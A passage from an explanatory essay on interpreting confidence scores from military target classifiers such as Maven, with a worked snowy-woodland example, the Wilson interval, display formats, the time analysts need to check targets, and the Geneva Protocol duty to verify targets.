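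Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of sound judgement, because thorough testing is normally a good reason for trust. But in the experiment, advisers described as well tested were right no more often than the others. The cadets were responding to a claim of reliability they could not check, much like an operator who trusts a label because its confidence score is high.

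None of these experiments gave experienced soldiers scores from a real target classifier. They show that scores can help, but not how often an analyst using Maven accepts a wrong label.

### Five questions to ask about a score

Suppose a system reports "tank, 0.93" for an object in snowy woodland. Before relying on the number, an operator should be able to answer five questions:

1. What exactly is scored?
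2. Where was the score checked?
3. How common are targets here?
4. Is this input familiar?
5. What independent evidence exists?

The score here applies to the label "tank". It does not measure whether the tank belongs to the enemy, still works or has a crew that is trying to surrender. If the system is a detector, the score may also include the detector's confidence that the box contains any object.

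Suppose the developers tested the classifier on summer images of open ground, and labels with scores near 0.93 were right about 93 per cent of the time. Since the snow fell, analysts have checked a random sample of 40 "tank" labels with similar scores in this woodland and found that 22, or 55 per cent, were right.

Forty is a small sample, so the true accuracy could be somewhat higher or lower. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range:

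interval = [p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of checks, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 0.55 and n = 40, the interval is (0.598 ± 0.161) ÷ 1.096, or roughly 40 to 69 per cent.

The 55 per cent figure should replace the 0.93. If labels like this were right 93 per cent of the time in the woodland, about 37 of the 40 should have been correct, and the chance of 22 or fewer would be less than one in a billion. Averaging the two figures would give 74 per cent, which is above the whole interval. Pooling the local checks with the developers' test would be worse still. If that test had 930 correct labels out of 1,000, the combined accuracy would be 91.5 per cent, because the summer sample is so much larger than the winter one.

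With 100 checks and the same accuracy, the range would narrow to between 45 and 64 per cent. With six correct out of ten, it would be 31 to 83 per cent, too wide to support much more than caution. The unit also has to start a new record after a thaw or a software update, because the old one no longer applies.

The local record already reflects how common tanks are in this woodland, so the operator should correct for prevalence only if the share of tanks has changed since the checks. If half the tanks have left and everything else has stayed, the classifier would now produce about 11 correct labels for every 18 wrong ones on the same ground, and the figure would drop to 38 per cent.

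The record also applies only to objects like those in the sample. If this one is under a kind of camouflage net that none of the 40 had, the 55 per cent may not hold, and no number is justified until someone has checked more objects under that kind of net. An OOD warning is a reason to look harder, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the object resembles those in the sample.

Independent evidence can then raise or lower the estimate. Suppose the unit has an infrared camera that detects a warm engine in 80 per cent of real tanks here, and in 20 per cent of the objects that the classifier wrongly labels as tanks. Detecting a warm engine multiplies the odds that the object is a tank by 0.80 ÷ 0.20, or 4, and detecting none divides them by 4.

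| | Before the infrared image | Warm engine seen | No warm engine seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 40% | 73% | 14% |
| Best estimate | 55% | 83% | 23% |
| High end of the range | 69% | 90% | 36% |

How much the infrared image helps depends on what the classifier gets wrong. If most of its mistakes are snow-covered rocks, a warm engine is strong evidence that the classifier is right. If most are trucks that have just been driven, 60 per cent of the mistakes may have warm engines, and the same image would raise the estimate only from 55 to 62 per cent.

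A second person looking at the original image adds less information than a new sensor would, and seeing "tank, 0.93" first may influence how they interpret it.

A 55 per cent chance that the classifier is right about an object is more than enough reason to send a drone for a closer look, but if operators attacked on that basis, 18 of every 40 such objects would turn out to be something else.

### How should the screen show it?

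The same information can lead to different decisions depending on how the screen presents it. These are five ways to display the label in the woodland:

| Format | What the operator sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Tank, 93% | Looks the same in tested and untested conditions |
| Frequency | 22 of 40 similar labels here were right | Needs a recent local record |
| Colour band | Tank, with a green border | 0.81 and 0.99 look alike, while 0.79 and 0.81 look different |
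| Warning | Tank, not tested in snow | People may ignore a warning that is always on |
| Withheld label | Image sent to an analyst without a label | Adds to the analysts' work |

People can interpret the same percentage differently. War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, an essay by a US military pilot and a data engineer, imagines a soldier whose tablet rates three approaching men as 59 per cent likely to be hostile. One soldier might treat this as a coin toss, and another as close to certain. The essay recommends training soldiers in probability and giving each unit specialists who can explain the software. Such training would help soldiers interpret a calibrated score, but it could not show them that a score is miscalibrated, such as when predictions scored at 0.93 are correct only 55 per cent of the time.

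People may understand frequencies better than probabilities. Zhang and colleagues chose frequencies because earlier research had found this, although they did not compare the two themselves. A frequency also shows the sample size. "22 of 40" and "550 of 1,000" are both 55 per cent, but the second is much firmer evidence. But the system should not simply turn a score of 0.93 into "93 times out of 100", because that sounds like a record of real checks.

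Operators can read colour bands quickly, which matters when they have 18 seconds to check 15 labels on a screen. But the bands hide how the system arrived at the colour. With the cut-off from the animal experiment, the raw score of 0.93 would get a green border, while the locally measured 55 per cent would get a yellow one.

The strongest case for warnings is that operators cannot tell from a score alone whether it applies to present conditions. In the opinion article *Military AI*, Oktenli argues that a score should always appear with the range of conditions in which testers validated it and an indication of whether the present case falls inside that range. Oktenli also proposes that the system's authority to act should shrink automatically when conditions change. That would work for changes in weather or radar angle, but not reliably for an unlisted vehicle.

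Withholding the label prevents operators from trusting it too much, but can also hide real targets. If the system removed all 40 checked labels from the screen, it would remove 18 wrong labels and the labels on 22 real tanks. A safer system would replace the label with a plain marker that shows where the object is, and send the image to an analyst.

None of these experiments compared all five formats, so the choice of format is partly a matter of judgement. For the tank in the woodland, a sensible display would be "possible tank; 22 of 40 similar labels right in snow here", with the raw score available to specialists. Where no local record exists, the screen should show that nobody has checked the score in these conditions.

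### Is there time to check?

Pfaff (2026), of the US Army War College, argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that ordinary standards of reliability work fairly well for classifiers, because operators can in principle verify a vehicle's identity and have the model retrained if it misidentified the vehicle. They cannot do this with a prediction of what the enemy will do next. Pfaff also cites an argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention.

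People may not be able to check targets as fast as AI systems process them. At a hearing in September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Manson reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Checking 5,000 targets for one minute each would take 83 hours, which is a day's work for about ten people on eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, it would take more than 100 people. Nobody has published how many people do this work, or how many of the 5,000 targets lead to a decision to strike.

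As a compromise, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* that software divide detections into low, moderate and high confidence. Depending on how much risk the commander accepts, high-confidence detections could skip the queue for an analyst's inspection, while doubtful ones would wait. A person would still make the final decision to fire, taking account of the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

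This would save time where the scores are calibrated, but in the snowy woodland it would remove a badly needed check. A label scored 0.93 would probably count as high confidence and skip the queue, so for every 40 such labels, the final officer would receive 18 mistakes that no analyst had inspected. The officer might reasonably assume that the "tank" label was well established. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier trained on exposed targets in summer is likely to make mistakes with hidden ones in winter, but their system still relies on the classifier's scores.

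The proposal would be safer if the software sorted detections by their measured local accuracy instead of the raw score, and still sent a random share of the high-scoring ones to analysts. Those checks would also keep the record of local accuracy up to date. As a further safeguard, Lowrance and colleagues recommend that analysts search some images without cues from the AI, to find targets it missed.

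The objection about time is stronger for some targets than for others. A Patriot crew facing an apparent missile had about a minute, and waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. In such cases, most of the checking has to happen beforehand, by testing the IFF equipment, narrowing the programmed rules and, as the Defense Science Board recommended, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. But a tank parked under trees may stay there for hours, and a building does not move. Lowrance and colleagues note that planners normally prepare attacks on expected targets 24 to 96 hours in advance. A force that attacks fixed targets faster than it can check them has often chosen that pace itself.

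### Why no score settles the duty to verify

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

A camera cannot recognise whether an object is a military objective. An object qualifies if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A classifier may correctly label both a working enemy tank and a burnt-out tank that civilians are stripping for scrap as "tank" with a score of 0.99. The working tank is normally a military objective, but the burnt-out one normally is not, so attacking it could be unlawful even though the label is correct.

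The law also sets no percentage above which a commander may stop checking. The duty to check applies to each attack and concerns what people did to find out about that particular target, while a score describes how often a group of similar labels is right. Which checks are feasible depends on the time, the equipment and the danger. Two commanders who see the same 0.99 could therefore have different obligations if one has a drone overhead and the other is under fire with no other source of information.

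Scores can still be part of verification. If a classifier has a good recent record in the same conditions, a commander may take its score into account, as they would a reliable scout's report. A well-tested system may notice a school bus that a tired analyst has missed. But a commander who knows that only 22 of 40 similar labels were right would find it hard to justify relying on the score of 0.93.

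A person's approval does not fulfil the duty by itself either. Oktenli points out that if the person defers to a score they cannot interpret, the record shows a human decision although the machine in effect made it. In the woodland example, if the tank threatens nobody and a drone can get a clear view of it in ten minutes, the commander has to wait for the drone, whether the score is 0.55 or 0.99.
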